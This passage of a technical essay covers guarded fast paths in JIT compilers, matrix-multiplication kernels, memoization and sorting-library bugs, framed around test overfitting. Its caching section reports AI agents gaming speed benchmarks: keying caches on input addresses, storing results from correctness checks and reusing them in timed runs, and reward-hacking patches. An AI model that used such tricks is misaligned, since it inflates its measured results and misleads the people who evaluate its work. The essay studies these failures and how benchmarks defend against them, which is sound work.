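CoreJIT keeps changing the program while running it, so its proof can't just compare one source program with one finished output, as an ordinary compiler proof does. Barrière and colleagues therefore nest a simulation inside their proof's invariant. At every moment, some simulation relates the current program to the original and matches the current state to a state of the original. Running an instruction preserves this match. When CoreJIT optimizes, the proof relates the new program to the previous one and chains this relation to the existing simulation. CoreJIT also has a fixed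 limit on the number of optimizations, so it can't optimize forever without running anything.

The heuristics $h$ come from a profiler, which watches the program and suggests what to optimize and which guards to add. CoreJIT checks each suggestion and leaves the program unchanged if an optimization fails, so bad suggestions can make the program slow but not wrong.

Neither Flückiger and colleagues' proof nor the 2021 CoreJIT proof covers the generation of machine code. The CoreJIT proof also omits the translation from the source language, a subset of Lua, and CoreJIT lacks some optimizations that a production compiler needs. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie, 2023) addressed machine code generation by reusing CompCert, an existing compiler with a correctness proof.

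Ebner's proof covers SafeJIT's finished executable files and all the machine code its compiler can generate. AI agents under one researcher wrote the engine and its 485,000 lines of proof in four weeks. The theorem guarantees only that SafeJIT never crashes, not that it computes what the JavaScript standard requires. An engine that always deoptimized would also satisfy it, so Ebner relies on benchmarks to show that the compiled code is worth having. In those benchmarks, the compiled code ran 2 to 25 times faster than the interpreter.

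### Guards in torch.compile

PyTorch is a Python library for machine learning. Its JIT compiler, torch.compile, works on functions whose inputs are mostly tensors, or arrays of numbers, and compiles each function when it is first called. According to PyTorch's *Inside torch.compile Guards* (2025), the compiler specializes the code on properties such as the input's shape, its number type and the device that holds it, and guards check these properties. Other guards check constants or the identity of particular objects. If the guards fail for every version compiled so far, PyTorch traces the original function again and compiles a new version.

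If a function that adds 1 to every element of an array is first called with three elements, PyTorch compiles code for length 3. A later call with four elements fails the shape guard and causes a recompilation. By default, PyTorch then tries to generate code that works for varying lengths.

Programmers can turn this off. PyTorch's *Dealing with Recompilations* (2025, last updated in July 2026) gives an example that does so and then calls a function with arrays of length 1 through 9. Each length needs its own compiled version, and the default limit is eight, so the ninth call runs eagerly, PyTorch's term for ordinary execution, one operation after another. The older versions remain in use, so a later call with length 5 is still fast, while one with length 9 is not.

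Plain numbers cause more trouble than arrays because PyTorch by default treats them as constants and guards on their exact value. If a model counts its own calls in an integer attribute, the value changes each time, so every compiled version is useless by the next call and the function soon reaches the recompilation limit. Each version is overfit to a single call, but the answers remain correct and the user loses only the time spent on compilation.

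PyTorch describes recompilation as necessary for soundness. Code compiled for an array of three elements could give a wrong result on an array of four.

### Specializing on observed inputs

JIT compilers can produce code that looks remarkably like a test-keyed branch. One of Barrière and colleagues' examples is the function

$$F(x, y, z) = \begin{cases} x^2 + y^2 + 1 & \text{if } z = 7 \\ xy & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

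Suppose the profiler finds that $x$ is 75 and $z$ is 7 whenever the program reaches the first case. CoreJIT can then generate a version that checks for those values and returns $5626 + y^2$, because $75^2 + 1 = 5626$. This version stores part of the answer behind a guard for particular inputs, much as program C returns 168 when $n = 1000$. Without the guard, it would be wrong for almost every other $x$.

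Unlike a test-keyed branch, a browser's just-in-time compiler specializes code for its own user's inputs, the pages that user has open. When those inputs change, the engine drops the old code and starts again. A programmer who writes a test-keyed branch specializes once, for the grader's inputs, and everyone else receives the result, even if they never use those inputs.

JIT compilation can still mislead a grader who times a function on one repeated input. The grader may be measuring code specialized for that input, and users with more varied inputs may see a much smaller speedup. But the specialization wasn't designed for the grader, and a user who repeats one input gets the same benefit.

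The fallback is also stronger than in most programs. It executes the program's own source code, which defines what the function is supposed to do, much as the reference implementation does for Ye and colleagues. The programmer may have written the wrong function, or the interpreter may depart from the language standard, but a correct compiler adds no errors. This also makes the removal check easy to run. Apple's Lockdown Mode and the strict security setting in Microsoft's Edge browser turn off JIT compilation for most sites to reduce the risk of attack. According to Ebner, this slows heavy computation by a factor of 1.5 to 10 or more.

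However, the CoreJIT theorem holds for every possible profiler, including one that reads the grader's test file and suggests guards for exactly the inputs in it. The resulting program would be correct on every input and pass the removal check, but its author would have chosen the guards for the same reason as program C's author.

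## Numerical libraries: kernels chosen by shape and type

Unlike a just-in-time compiler, which can wait to see a program's inputs, a numerical library has to be ready for arrays of any shape, so it usually contains many kernels for the same operation and a rule for choosing among them. Like the guards in torch.compile, the rule depends mainly on the arrays' shape and number type. Matrix multiplication is the best-studied case because so much scientific software and nearly every neural network rely on it.

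### Why no kernel is fastest for every shape

Multiplying an $M \times K$ matrix by a $K \times N$ matrix gives $MN$ outputs. Each is a sum of $K$ products, so the whole job takes about $2MNK$ arithmetic operations. The processor also has to fetch the numbers from memory. If each number takes two bytes and moves only once, the processor performs

$$\frac{2MNK}{2(MK + KN + MN)}$$

operations per byte. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* compares this ratio with the 138.9 operations that the company's V100 graphics processor (GPU) can do in the time it takes to move one byte. If all three dimensions are 8,192, the ratio is 2,730 and arithmetic limits the speed. If $N$ drops to 128, the ratio is 124.1 and memory limits it.

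In practice, a processor has to fetch numbers from memory more than once, because its fast cache holds only small pieces of a large matrix. Kernels therefore work on blocks that fit in the cache and use each block as often as possible before fetching the next. On a GPU, a kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and computes many of them at once. With tiles of 256 × 128 outputs, it uses each fetched number more often than with tiles of 64 × 64, but there are an eighth as many tiles, which can leave much of the GPU idle if the matrix is small.

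The number of tiles affects running time even for large matrices. NVIDIA's A100 has 108 multiprocessors, each of which can compute one 256 × 128 tile at a time. An output of 2,304 × 1,536 needs exactly 108 tiles. Adding eight columns raises that to 117, so nine tiles must run in a second round and the job takes about twice as long.

Number types matter because the hardware multiplies numbers in groups of fixed width. NVIDIA recommends dimensions that fill multiples of 16 bytes, which means multiples of eight for 16-bit numbers and two for 64-bit numbers.

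Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels. Its tutorial *Matrix Multiplication* compares a short example kernel with NVIDIA's library, cuBLAS, on 31 sizes of square matrix. cuBLAS was faster at 26 sizes, the two tied at three, and the tutorial's kernel was faster at sizes 896 and 1,792.

### Finishing the edges

Tiles rarely fit a matrix exactly. Suppose a kernel uses 4 × 4 tiles to multiply a 10 × 10 matrix by a 10 × 7 matrix, adding the products four at a time. The method in Triton's tutorial would handle this as follows, counting rows and columns from zero:

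1. The kernel rounds up to three rows and two columns of tiles. These six tiles have 96 positions for 70 outputs.
2. The last tile covers rows 8 to 11 and columns 4 to 7, but rows 10 and 11 and column 7 don't exist. The kernel reads rows 0 and 1 and column 0 instead, so it never reads past the end of a row or column.
3. Each output needs ten products, which the kernel adds in groups of four, four and two. It fills the last group with zeros, which don't change the sum.
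4. Before writing the results, the kernel discards every position outside the 10 × 7 output. It keeps only six of the last tile's 16 values.

The kernel does 96 × 12 = 1,152 multiplications, although the answer needs only 700. The waste can also be large at realistic sizes. With 128 × 128 tiles, a 256 × 256 output needs four tiles and a 257 × 256 output needs six, which is 50% more arithmetic for 0.39% more useful work.

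A test can easily miss mistakes in this edge code. The tutorial checks its kernel on 512 × 512 matrices, and every tile size it offers divides 512 evenly, so a mistake in steps 2 to 4 could go unnoticed. Bentley and McIlroy's sorting tests avoided this problem by including sizes just above and below 1,024.

### How deployed libraries choose

When someone installs ATLAS, a linear algebra library, a program generates many versions of a small multiplication routine, times them on the user's computer and keeps the fastest (Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra, 2000, *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project*). It chooses the block size, $N_B$, to make the best use of the cache. Separate cleanup code handles the remainder when $N_B$ doesn't evenly divide the matrix's dimensions.

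Before multiplying matrices, ATLAS normally copies them so that each block is contiguous in memory. Copying time grows with $n^2$ and multiplication time with $n^3$, so copying is worthwhile only for large enough matrices. A second routine works directly on the user's arrays. During installation, ATLAS times both routines on matrices of various shapes, increasing the size until copying is faster, and uses these crossover points as guards. On some computers and for some shapes, copying is never faster. ATLAS also uses the second routine if it can't allocate enough memory for the copies, which can happen with a matrix of any size. That routine therefore has to be fully general, and removing the copying path would affect only speed.

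FFTW computes the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of $n$ numbers into $n$ frequencies. It chooses how to compute the transform at run time, before computing it. Frigo and Johnson explain in *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3* that the library includes about 150 codelets, routines for small transforms of one fixed size each. A planner combines these codelets into plans for larger transforms. If $n = n_1 n_2$, the transform reduces to $n_2$ transforms of length $n_1$, some multiplications, and $n_1$ transforms of length $n_2$. A transform of length 30 can therefore split into transforms of lengths 2, 3 and 5, in several orders. The planner times many such plans and keeps the fastest.

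A large prime length such as 1,009 can't be split into smaller factors, so FFTW includes two algorithms for these lengths. Rader's algorithm turns the problem into one of length 1,008, which is 16 × 9 × 7, and Bluestein's algorithm works for any length. If one codelet were deleted, the planner would choose another route, but deleting all of them would remove the code that Frigo and Johnson say does "all the real work". FFTW therefore fails a literal removal check for the same reason as libc++'s sort.

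FFTW's planner receives the arrays' sizes, layout and location in memory, but not the numbers in them. A plan that returned the stored transform of one signal would be wrong for nearly every other signal of the same length. The ReLU kernel in *KernelBench-Verified* had the same fault, because it returned its input unchanged and so was wrong for any input containing a negative number.

cuBLAS does not normally time anything on the user's machine. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing Grouped GEMM APIs in cuBLAS and More Performance Updates*, it uses a recommender system trained on timings from a large number of multiplications. In NVIDIA's example, the recommended kernels reached 93% of the best available speed on average. For some shapes the system picks a slower kernel even though cuBLAS contains a faster one, so users can ask for a list of candidates and time them. Timing everything is expensive.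 For the multiplications used in training one large language model, NVIDIA found that an exhaustive search took over 700 minutes, while building and timing 16 recommended kernels took about 150 and reached 96% of the best speed.

In Triton, the programmer lists several configurations, such as tile sizes, and names some kernel arguments as a key. The tutorial's key is the dimensions $M$, $N$ and $K$, so Triton times every configuration when it encounters a new combination of them. All the configurations run the same source code, which handles any shape, so there is no separate general path. But Triton's documentation warns that timing runs the kernel repeatedly, so a kernel that adds to an existing array will add once for each run unless the programmer tells Triton to reset or restore the array.

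*FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies shape dispatch to kernels written by AI models. The system benchmarks the kernels in advance and builds a table of the fastest acceptable one for each shape. While a language model is serving users, the system looks up each call in the table, with the original function as the fallback. The lookup adds one or two microseconds per call. In *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026), the AI model that writes a kernel can also write the dispatch function that lists the kernel's valid settings.

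### Correct kernels that disagree

Two correct sorting routines return the same list, except perhaps for the order of ties. Two correct multiplication kernels may return different numbers. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three decimal digits,

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100,$$
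$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101.$$

In the first line, rounding discards 0.4 twice. In the second, the two small numbers add up to 0.8, which is large enough to change the rounded result. The exact sum is 100.8, so neither result is exact.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a more extreme case in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, where $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

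Each output of a matrix multiplication is a long sum, and kernels add it in different orders. One kernel may have a single processor core add all $K$ products. Another, known as split-K, divides them among several cores and then adds the partial sums, which keeps more of the GPU busy when the output is small. "The fast path agrees with the general path" therefore has to mean agreement within a tolerance. Xing and colleagues accept an output $y$ if it differs from the reference output $y_{\text{ref}}$ by no more than

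$$\epsilon_{\text{abs}} + \epsilon_{\text{rel}}\,|y_{\text{ref}}|.$$

With $\epsilon_{\text{rel}} = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_{\text{abs}} = 0$, this check accepts 100 where the reference is 101 but rejects 0 where the reference is 0.1, even though both differences come from rounding alone. A larger $\epsilon_{\text{abs}}$ would accept both, but it would also accept some real errors in small outputs. The right tolerance also depends on the number type. Triton's tutorial allows a difference of 0.01 for 16-bit inputs and 0.125 for 8-bit inputs.

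For low-precision kernels, Xing and colleagues allow some outputs to miss the tolerance, for example by requiring only 95% to meet it. That could hide a mistake at the edges. If a matrix has 4,097 rows and the tiles have 128, one row is left over, and a kernel could get that entire row wrong and still have more than 99.9% of its outputs right. The risk is realistic because the few numerical errors that Xing and colleagues found in AI-written kernels came mainly from incorrect padding at large sizes.

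### When batch size changes the answer

Small rounding differences can change the text a language model produces. A model that always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) should give the same text for the same prompt, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish, which many people had blamed, is not the main cause. The kernels that compute a language model's output return identical results when they run again on identical inputs.

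The main cause is shape dispatch. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests, or batch size, is one dimension of the matrices. When it changes, the library may choose a different kernel, tile or way of splitting the sums. In one test, the lab multiplied a row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each output was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each, which largely cancel. Users don't control the batch size, since it depends on how many other people are using the server.

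The lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most probable token. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The two choices must have had nearly equal probability, so a rounding difference was enough to reverse their order, and from then on the model was continuing from a different text.

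To fix this, the lab replaced the kernels with ones that add in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, it used one configuration for all shapes. For attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, it fixed the length of the partial sums instead of their number. It would divide 1,000 elements, for example, into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, not into four of 250. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. The new multiplication kernel was about 20% slower than cuBLAS. On a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

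This is close to a removal check on a working system, and it changed more than speed. Whether the original kernels were at fault depends on the specification. NVIDIA warns users of one of its libraries that identical inputs may not give bit-identical results if the memory layout, GPU architecture or number of threads changes. The kernels were correct by that standard, but someone who needs to reproduce a result needs a stricter one.

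The difference also matters in reinforcement learning, where one program generates a model's answers and another updates the model. Their kernels may compute slightly different probabilities. In the lab's experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch. When the lab made the two programs agree exactly, training went smoothly without the correction.

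Less than two weeks later, LMSYS added the lab's approach to SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, and reported the results in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the new mode always produced one. The new mode was 34% slower on average with two of its three attention kernels, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Other libraries also let users choose. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* describes modes that guarantee bit-for-bit identical results under certain conditions. NVIDIA offers sums that are identical even on different GPUs but take 20% to 30% longer on large problems.

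### Autotuning and overfitting

Autotuning resembles test overfitting in that it selects kernels by their measured speed on chosen shapes, and it can itself overfit. According to ATLAS's list of known errors, block sizes tuned for matrix multiplication slowed down other linear-algebra routines on small problems. ATLAS's *Finding a good NB* tells developers to confirm that a large block size doesn't slow down a complete application, particularly on smaller problems, a check that works like a held-out test for speed.

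A bad choice of kernel normally only makes the multiplication slower, because every candidate is supposed to do the whole multiplication. When a processor keeps changing its clock speed to save power, the timings ATLAS uses to choose kernels become "essentially meaningless", but the library it builds still multiplies correctly. Correctness depends on the kernels, and one of ATLAS's special cases for complex numbers did return wrong answers.

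The tuned shapes are also meant to represent real use. Whaley and colleagues say timings should reproduce the conditions in which programs will call the routine, including whether the data is already in the cache. Xing and colleagues collected their shapes by running language models on ShareGPT prompts, and kept about 50 sample inputs for each kernel definition. Shapes outside the tuned set still get a maintained kernel.

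None of this is visible in the guard. A company that knew a benchmark timed only 4,096 × 4,096 matrices could tune a kernel for that size and leave every other size to its general code. The results would be correct to within rounding error, but the published speed would be a poor guide to the speed at other sizes. Still, the tuned kernel would have to multiply the matrices, unlike program C, which returns 168, and anyone with matrices of that size would benefit.

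## Memoization and caches: stored answers filled by the general computation

Unlike a tuned kernel, which still multiplies the matrices, a cache skips the computation. Program B in the prime-counting example memoizes its answers, so after running on the visible tests, its table holds the same three entries that program D's author typed in by hand. Both programs compare the input with exact values and return a stored number, yet programmers regard B as good practice and D as cheating.

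### Rule and rote

Michie proposed memoization in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning* (1968) because he wanted computers to learn from experience and so make their own programs more efficient. Popplestone's 1998 summary of that article, *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, quotes its central proposal that every function should have a "rule part", which computes the answer, and a "rote part", which is a lookup table. The machine chooses between them automatically and adds an entry to the table each time it evaluates the function by rule. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already used a similar method in 1959 called rote learning, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks identifies with memoization.

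Michie's example was the factorial function, with a table limited to 100 entries. The savings are larger for a function that keeps asking itself the same question, such as the Fibonacci sequence, where $F(0) = 0$, $F(1) = 1$ and $F(n) = F(n-1) + F(n-2)$. With an empty table, a memoized version computes $F(5)$ as follows:

1. $F(5)$ is not in the table, so the function calls $F(4)$, which calls $F(3)$, then $F(2)$, then $F(1)$. The table has none of these either.
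2. $F(1)$ returns 1 and $F(0)$ returns 0. The function stores both, adds them, and stores $F(2) = 1$.
3. $F(3)$ still needs $F(1)$, finds it in the table, and stores 2.
4. $F(4)$ finds $F(2)$ and stores 3. $F(5)$ finds $F(3)$ and stores 5.

That makes nine calls, three of which are lookups. Without the table there are 15 calls, because the function works out $F(3)$ twice and $F(2)$ three times. In general the plain version makes $2F(n+1) - 1$ calls and the memoized one $2n - 1$.

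| $n$ | Calls without a table | Calls with a table |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 177 | 19 |
| 20 | 21,891 | 39 |
| 30 | 2,692,537 | 59 |

A memoized function has a guarded fast path. The guard checks whether the input is in the table, the fast path looks up the stored answer, and the general path computes it. Unlike a sorting library's cutoff, this guard lets no inputs through at first and lets more through as the program fills the table.

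### When a cache is invisible

If four conditions hold, a caller can detect a cache only by timing it. The example of failure given for the second condition is real, and the other three are invented.

- The function's answer depends only on its inputs, and the function does nothing besides returning it. Suppose a shop memoizes a function that takes a customer's name and returns the next free order number. The customer's second order then gets the same number as the first.
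- The key, which is what the program looks up in the table, includes everything that affects the answer. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to speed up GPU code. The model learned to store results under the memory addresses of the inputs. When a different input turned up at a stored address, the code returned the old answer.
- Nobody alters a stored value. Suppose a function returns the list of primes below 10, and one caller deletes the 2 because it wants only odd primes. If the function handed over the stored list itself and not a copy, every later caller gets 3, 5 and 7.
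- The program drops entries that have gone out of date. Suppose the shop stores each basket's total under the basket's number. After the customer adds an item, the checkout shows the old total until the program removes that entry.

The fourth condition is arguably a special case of the second, since the basket's contents affect the total and the key leaves them out. Programmers treat it separately because a complete key can be slow to build, which is also why someone might use an address as a key. If a kernel reads each number in an array once, building a key from the whole array takes about as long as running the kernel, so a cache for such a kernel saves much time only if its key is incomplete.

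In all four failures, the general path is correct, but the program as a whole is wrong. The special-casing in these programs counts as legitimate under the existence reading but not under the other two.

### The usual defense

When the conditions hold, the general computation produced every value in the table. Emptying the table therefore changes only speed, so program B passes the removal check.

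A program whose cache is filled by its general computation can't pass a test that the computation alone would fail, unless the test has a time limit. If program B's general code were wrong at $n = 1000$, its table would hold the same wrong answer. Program D passes only because its stored answers didn't come from its own general code.

Michie's proposal was broader than modern memoization and lacked this protection. He also allowed the rule to modify itself to agree better with the table, and Popplestone adds that the table's contents might have come from somewhere other than the rule. Such a program fits its general path to given answers.

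### A table filled before delivery

Suppose the author of program B runs it on 10, 100 and 1000, then delivers it with the saved table. The general computation produced every entry, and the program would give the same answers if the table were empty. But at $n = 1000$ it does exactly what program C does. A reader couldn't tell whether the author had computed 168 with the general code or copied it from the test file, and the output would be the same either way. The usual defense, taken alone, therefore also justifies program C.

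Filling tables in advance is also ordinary engineering. Programs ship with $\pi$ as a stored constant. There are only 65,536 half-precision (16-bit) numbers, so a table can cover all of them, and the section on labelling studies returns to a half-precision lookup table that GPT-5 wrote. A complete table helps every user, while a table with three entries helps only the people who ask for those three. (The compiler made of stored outputs in *SpecBench* is a simpler case, because it had no general computation behind its table.)

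Database vendors ran into this problem in the 1990s with TPC-D, a benchmark from an industry body called the Transaction Processing Performance Council that timed a set of business queries. According to *The Making of TPC-DS*, the benchmark spurred the development of summary tables, which hold partly computed answers. The database updated these tables automatically and used them without any change to the queries, so they met the fourth condition. They cut query times so much that the main score rose out of proportion, and the council decided that TPC-D was "effectively broken". In April 1999 it split the benchmark into TPC-H, which represents users who ask unplanned questions, and TPC-R, which the council describes as similar except that it permits optimizations "based on advance knowledge of the queries".

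The split seems right, because a company that runs the same reports every night gains from summary tables built for them, while an analyst with a new question may gain nothing. Cui and colleagues take a similar view of AI agents. They write that specializing for a fixed deployment workload can be sound engineering, so a benchmark's designers have to decide whether to measure speed on one workload or across a family of them.

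### A cache inside the timing loop

Single timings are noisy, so benchmarks usually run the same code many times. If the input never changes, a memoized function can compute the result once and look it up in its cache on every later run.

Let $T$ be the time for the real computation, $\ell$ the time for a lookup, and $n$ the number of repetitions. Only the first repetition computes anything, so the average time is

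$$\ell + \frac{T}{n}.$$

If $T$ is 100 milliseconds, $\ell$ is 0.01 milliseconds and the benchmark repeats the run 50 times, the average is 2.01 milliseconds and the apparent speedup is almost 50. Many benchmarks also do a few untimed runs first to warm up the machine. The real computation then happens before the clock starts, so the apparent speedup rises to 10,000.

AI agents can use caches to inflate their benchmark scores. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) relaxed their benchmark's protections to see whether each was necessary. With fixed inputs, one program written by Qwen3.8-27B scored a 5,309-fold speedup because it had stored its result under the input's address and a few sampled elements. On new inputs the speedup was 20-fold, so the underlying code was a real improvement and the lookups multiplied its score by about 265. The key was also incomplete, so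 the program could return an old result if an element outside the sample changed.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, reports that some agents computed a result during the correctness check, stored it, and returned copies during timed runs. Its test program now copies the inputs to new addresses before each timed run, which defeats caches keyed on addresses. A cache keyed on content could still work because the copies contain the same numbers, so a model judge reads the code to look for one. The processor's own cache can also distort the timing, though less severely, by retaining data from the previous run. The test program clears it by overwriting 256 megabytes of memory before each timed run.

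*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much the timing method matters. Deng and colleagues had an agent speed up Python libraries on 100 tasks, with the measured time as its only feedback. The agent matched a human expert's speedup (to within 5%) on 62% of the tasks, but a detector flagged 18 of those patches as reward hacks, leaving 44%. Fourteen of the 18 kept results or other state between runs. One patch to the data library pandas stored rendered tables because the timed script kept rendering the same six objects. When the researchers repeated the experiment but timed only the first run, the number of flagged patches fell to three. The raw score dropped to 49%, nearly all of it from the loss of hacks, while the score without hacks rose slightly to 46%.

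The tasks came from *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that already had a protection against this. It runs each repetition in a fresh process, a separate copy of the program, so nothing that one repetition stores is available to the next. But a repetition can contain several runs. In one of the paper's examples, each process runs the workload five times, so a cache could still turn four of the five runs into lookups.

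A benchmark can catch one kind of cache and miss another. Replacing the grader's inputs exposes a table filled before delivery, because the new inputs aren't in it, but not a cache that fills itself, which stores the new answer on the first run and finds it on the second. Timing only the first run exposes the self-filling cache but not the prefilled table, which is fast from the start. Budanaz and colleagues cover both cases by drawing inputs from a secret seed and changing them between repetitions.

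### When reuse is a real gain

Reuse within a single call is always a real gain if it saves time. The memoized Fibonacci function needs 59 calls for $n = 30$ even when its table starts empty, because the repeated subproblems arise within the computation itself. Starting a fresh process for each run therefore doesn't reduce the gain.

Reuse across calls depends on how often users repeat themselves. If a fraction $p$ of calls find their answer in the table, the speedup is

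$$\frac{T}{\ell + (1 - p)\,T}.$$

With the times used above, the speedup is about 10 times if 90% of calls are repeats and 2 times if half are. If no calls are repeats, the cache makes the program very slightly slower. A benchmark that runs one input 50 times sets $p$, the share of repeated calls, to 98%, whatever the share is in actual use. The speedup it measures is accurate only for users who repeat inputs that often.

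Banning reuse would therefore be a mistake. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has agents speed up whole applications, changes to what the program computes or reuses appeared in 225 of 476 labelled runs, compared with 40 for changes to compiler and build settings. Still, agents seem to use caches too readily. Shetty and Jain (2025), who work on the optimization benchmark GSO, list memoized calls among the ways models fake speedups. Ma and colleagues found that models tended to add persistent caches and shortcuts where human experts restructured the code to do less work per element, a change that helps whether or not an input repeats.

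Some benchmarks of language-model servers handle the difference openly. A server can store its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. SemiAnalysis' *Prefix caching* explains that the company's InferenceX benchmark turns this cache off for prompts made of random tokens, to measure all the work of processing a prompt. For AI agents, which resend a growing history at every step, its AgentX benchmark leaves the cache on and reports the hit rate, $p$, beside each result. Kubernetes' *Prefix Cache Aware Benchmarking* generates prompts with shared beginnings to test the cache itself.

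Deng and colleagues report no such rate for the pandas patches, and one can't be estimated from a script that renders the same six tables in a loop. Some of those caches might help an analyst who keeps redrawing one table. Finding out would require measuring how often analysts do that and checking that the cache drops its entry when the table changes.

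## Failure reports: general paths that were wrong, untested or wrongly bypassed

A program that caches its own answers is only as reliable as the code that computes them. General code can be wrong even in a library that billions of devices use, and if few inputs reach it, programmers may not notice the error for decades. Even when the general code is correct, the program can fail if the guard wrongly sends an input to the fast path. Published failure reports describe all of these faults in both production software and code that AI agents wrote for a grader.

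### Timsort's merge rule

Timsort's original merge policy was meant to keep each waiting run longer than the next two combined. If the lengths of the waiting runs are $r_1, \ldots, r_k$, from oldest to newest, the invariant is

$$r_i > r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} \quad \text{and} \quad r_{i+1} > r_{i+2} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, k-2.$$

After adding a run, the sort merges neighbors until the newest three runs satisfy these conditions. The designers assumed that the older runs would then satisfy them too, but here is a case where they don't:

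1. The waiting runs have lengths 120, 80, 25 and 20, which satisfy the invariant.
2. The sort adds a run of 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, it merges the 25 and the 20, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30.
3. It checks the newest three. 80 is more than 45 + 30, and 45 is more than 30, so it stops merging.
4. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the oldest run now breaks the invariant.

This doesn't put any elements in the wrong order, because Timsort merges all the runs in the end, but it can overflow the fixed-size list where Java's version keeps the run lengths. Its author relied on the invariant to choose the list's size. With a minimum run of 16, the lengths counted back from the newest would be at least 16, 17, 34, 52 and so on, growing fast enough that 40 slots would do for the longest array Java allows. When runs break the invariant, more of them can be waiting to be merged at once. An array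 of 67,108,864 elements can then need 41 slots, which crashes Java's sort.

De Gouw and de Boer's group found this bug through an attempted proof rather than a failing test. They set out in 2013 to prove Timsort correct and couldn't, because the invariant didn't hold (*Fixing the Sorting Algorithm for Android, Java and Python*, 2015). They then built an input that made the sort crash. Their fix checks one more run after each merge and makes the sort about 0.3% slower on average. Python had the same faulty rule, and its developers quickly adopted the fix, although Python's larger list made a crash even less likely. A later analysis of Timsort's running time found another bug in the Java version that could make a sort fail.

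Merging is Timsort's general path, so for years Java's sort failed both the whole-program reading and the removal reading. Yet nobody would call this test overfitting. An ordinary test suite would be very unlikely to include an array of 67 million elements with such an intricate pattern of runs. A grader that rejected every program whose general path fails on some valid input would put Java's sort in the same category as program D.

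### glibc's two sorting methods

The GNU C Library, or glibc, supplies basic functions to most Linux programs. Its `qsort` function, despite the name, normally uses merge sort, which needs a temporary copy of the array. Until late 2023, it switched to an in-place quicksort if the copy would take more than a quarter of the computer's memory or if the memory couldn't be allocated. The guard therefore depended on the machine's state as well as the input, so a tester who controlled only the input couldn't reliably choose which path ran.

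The quicksort had contained a fault since 1992 or earlier. It finished with an insertion sort that, to save time, never checked whether it had reached the start of the array. It relied on the first element being the smallest, which may not hold if the caller's comparison function is inconsistent. Many programmers compare two integers $a$ and $b$ by returning $a - b$, where a negative result means that $a$ is less than $b$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $0 - (-2^{31})$ overflows to $-2^{31}$, so the result is negative whichever order 0 and $-2^{31}$ are compared in. The insertion sort can then run past the start of the array and overwrite other memory.

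Qualys' *Out-of-bounds read & write in the glibc's qsort()* (2024) describes how the security company found this. Its researchers put a random number on each side of an array of zeros with one $-2^{31}$ in it, sorted the array with the faulty comparison, and checked whether the two numbers had changed. They ran this in a loop and saw no change, then read the source code and learned that they had been testing merge sort. When they limited the program's memory so that quicksort ran, the numbers changed almost immediately.

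glibc's security team replied that the C standard leaves the result undefined when the comparison function is inconsistent, so the fault lay with the calling programs. By that argument such calls are outside the domain $D$, and none of the three readings counts them against the library. But with the same bad comparison, merge sort only returns a badly ordered array, while the fallback could corrupt memory.

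glibc's developers had already fixed the fault, as part of a larger change, when Qualys reported it in December 2023. On October 31, *stdlib* (Zanella, 2023) replaced merge sort with an introsort that needs no copy. Zanella's reasons included the unpredictable delays that allocating memory causes and the possibility that a virtual machine misreports how much memory it has. Removing merge sort was close to a removal check on a library that most Linux programs use, because the old fallback's insertion sort then ran on ordinary inputs. Qualys suspects that this is why the developers noticed the missing check.

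The change also affected the order of equal elements. Merge sort is stable, meaning that it keeps them in their original order, and introsort isn't. The C standard doesn't require stability, but many programs had come to depend on it. Zanella (2024), in *stdlib*, called this an instance of Hyrum's law, which holds that if enough people use a program, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors. Glibc's developers couldn't fix everyone else's programs the way Google's team could fix its own tests when it had the same problem with ties. Introsort had also turned out to be no faster. Zanella proposed restoring merge sort on December 6 and did so on January 15, 2024, before any release went out without it.

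The restored version falls back to heapsort when memory runs out. Heapsort isn't stable either, so a program that depends on the order of ties can still get a different result when that happens. Red Hat's *glibc*, a note on the same change in the company's version of Linux, warns users about this.

The new fallback also had a bug that left arrays of exactly two elements unsorted. The heapsort code came from the introsort, where insertion sort had handled such short arrays, so the heapsort test began at three elements. One day after the restoration, Chiu (2024), in *stdlib*, fixed the bug by changing the test to begin at two.

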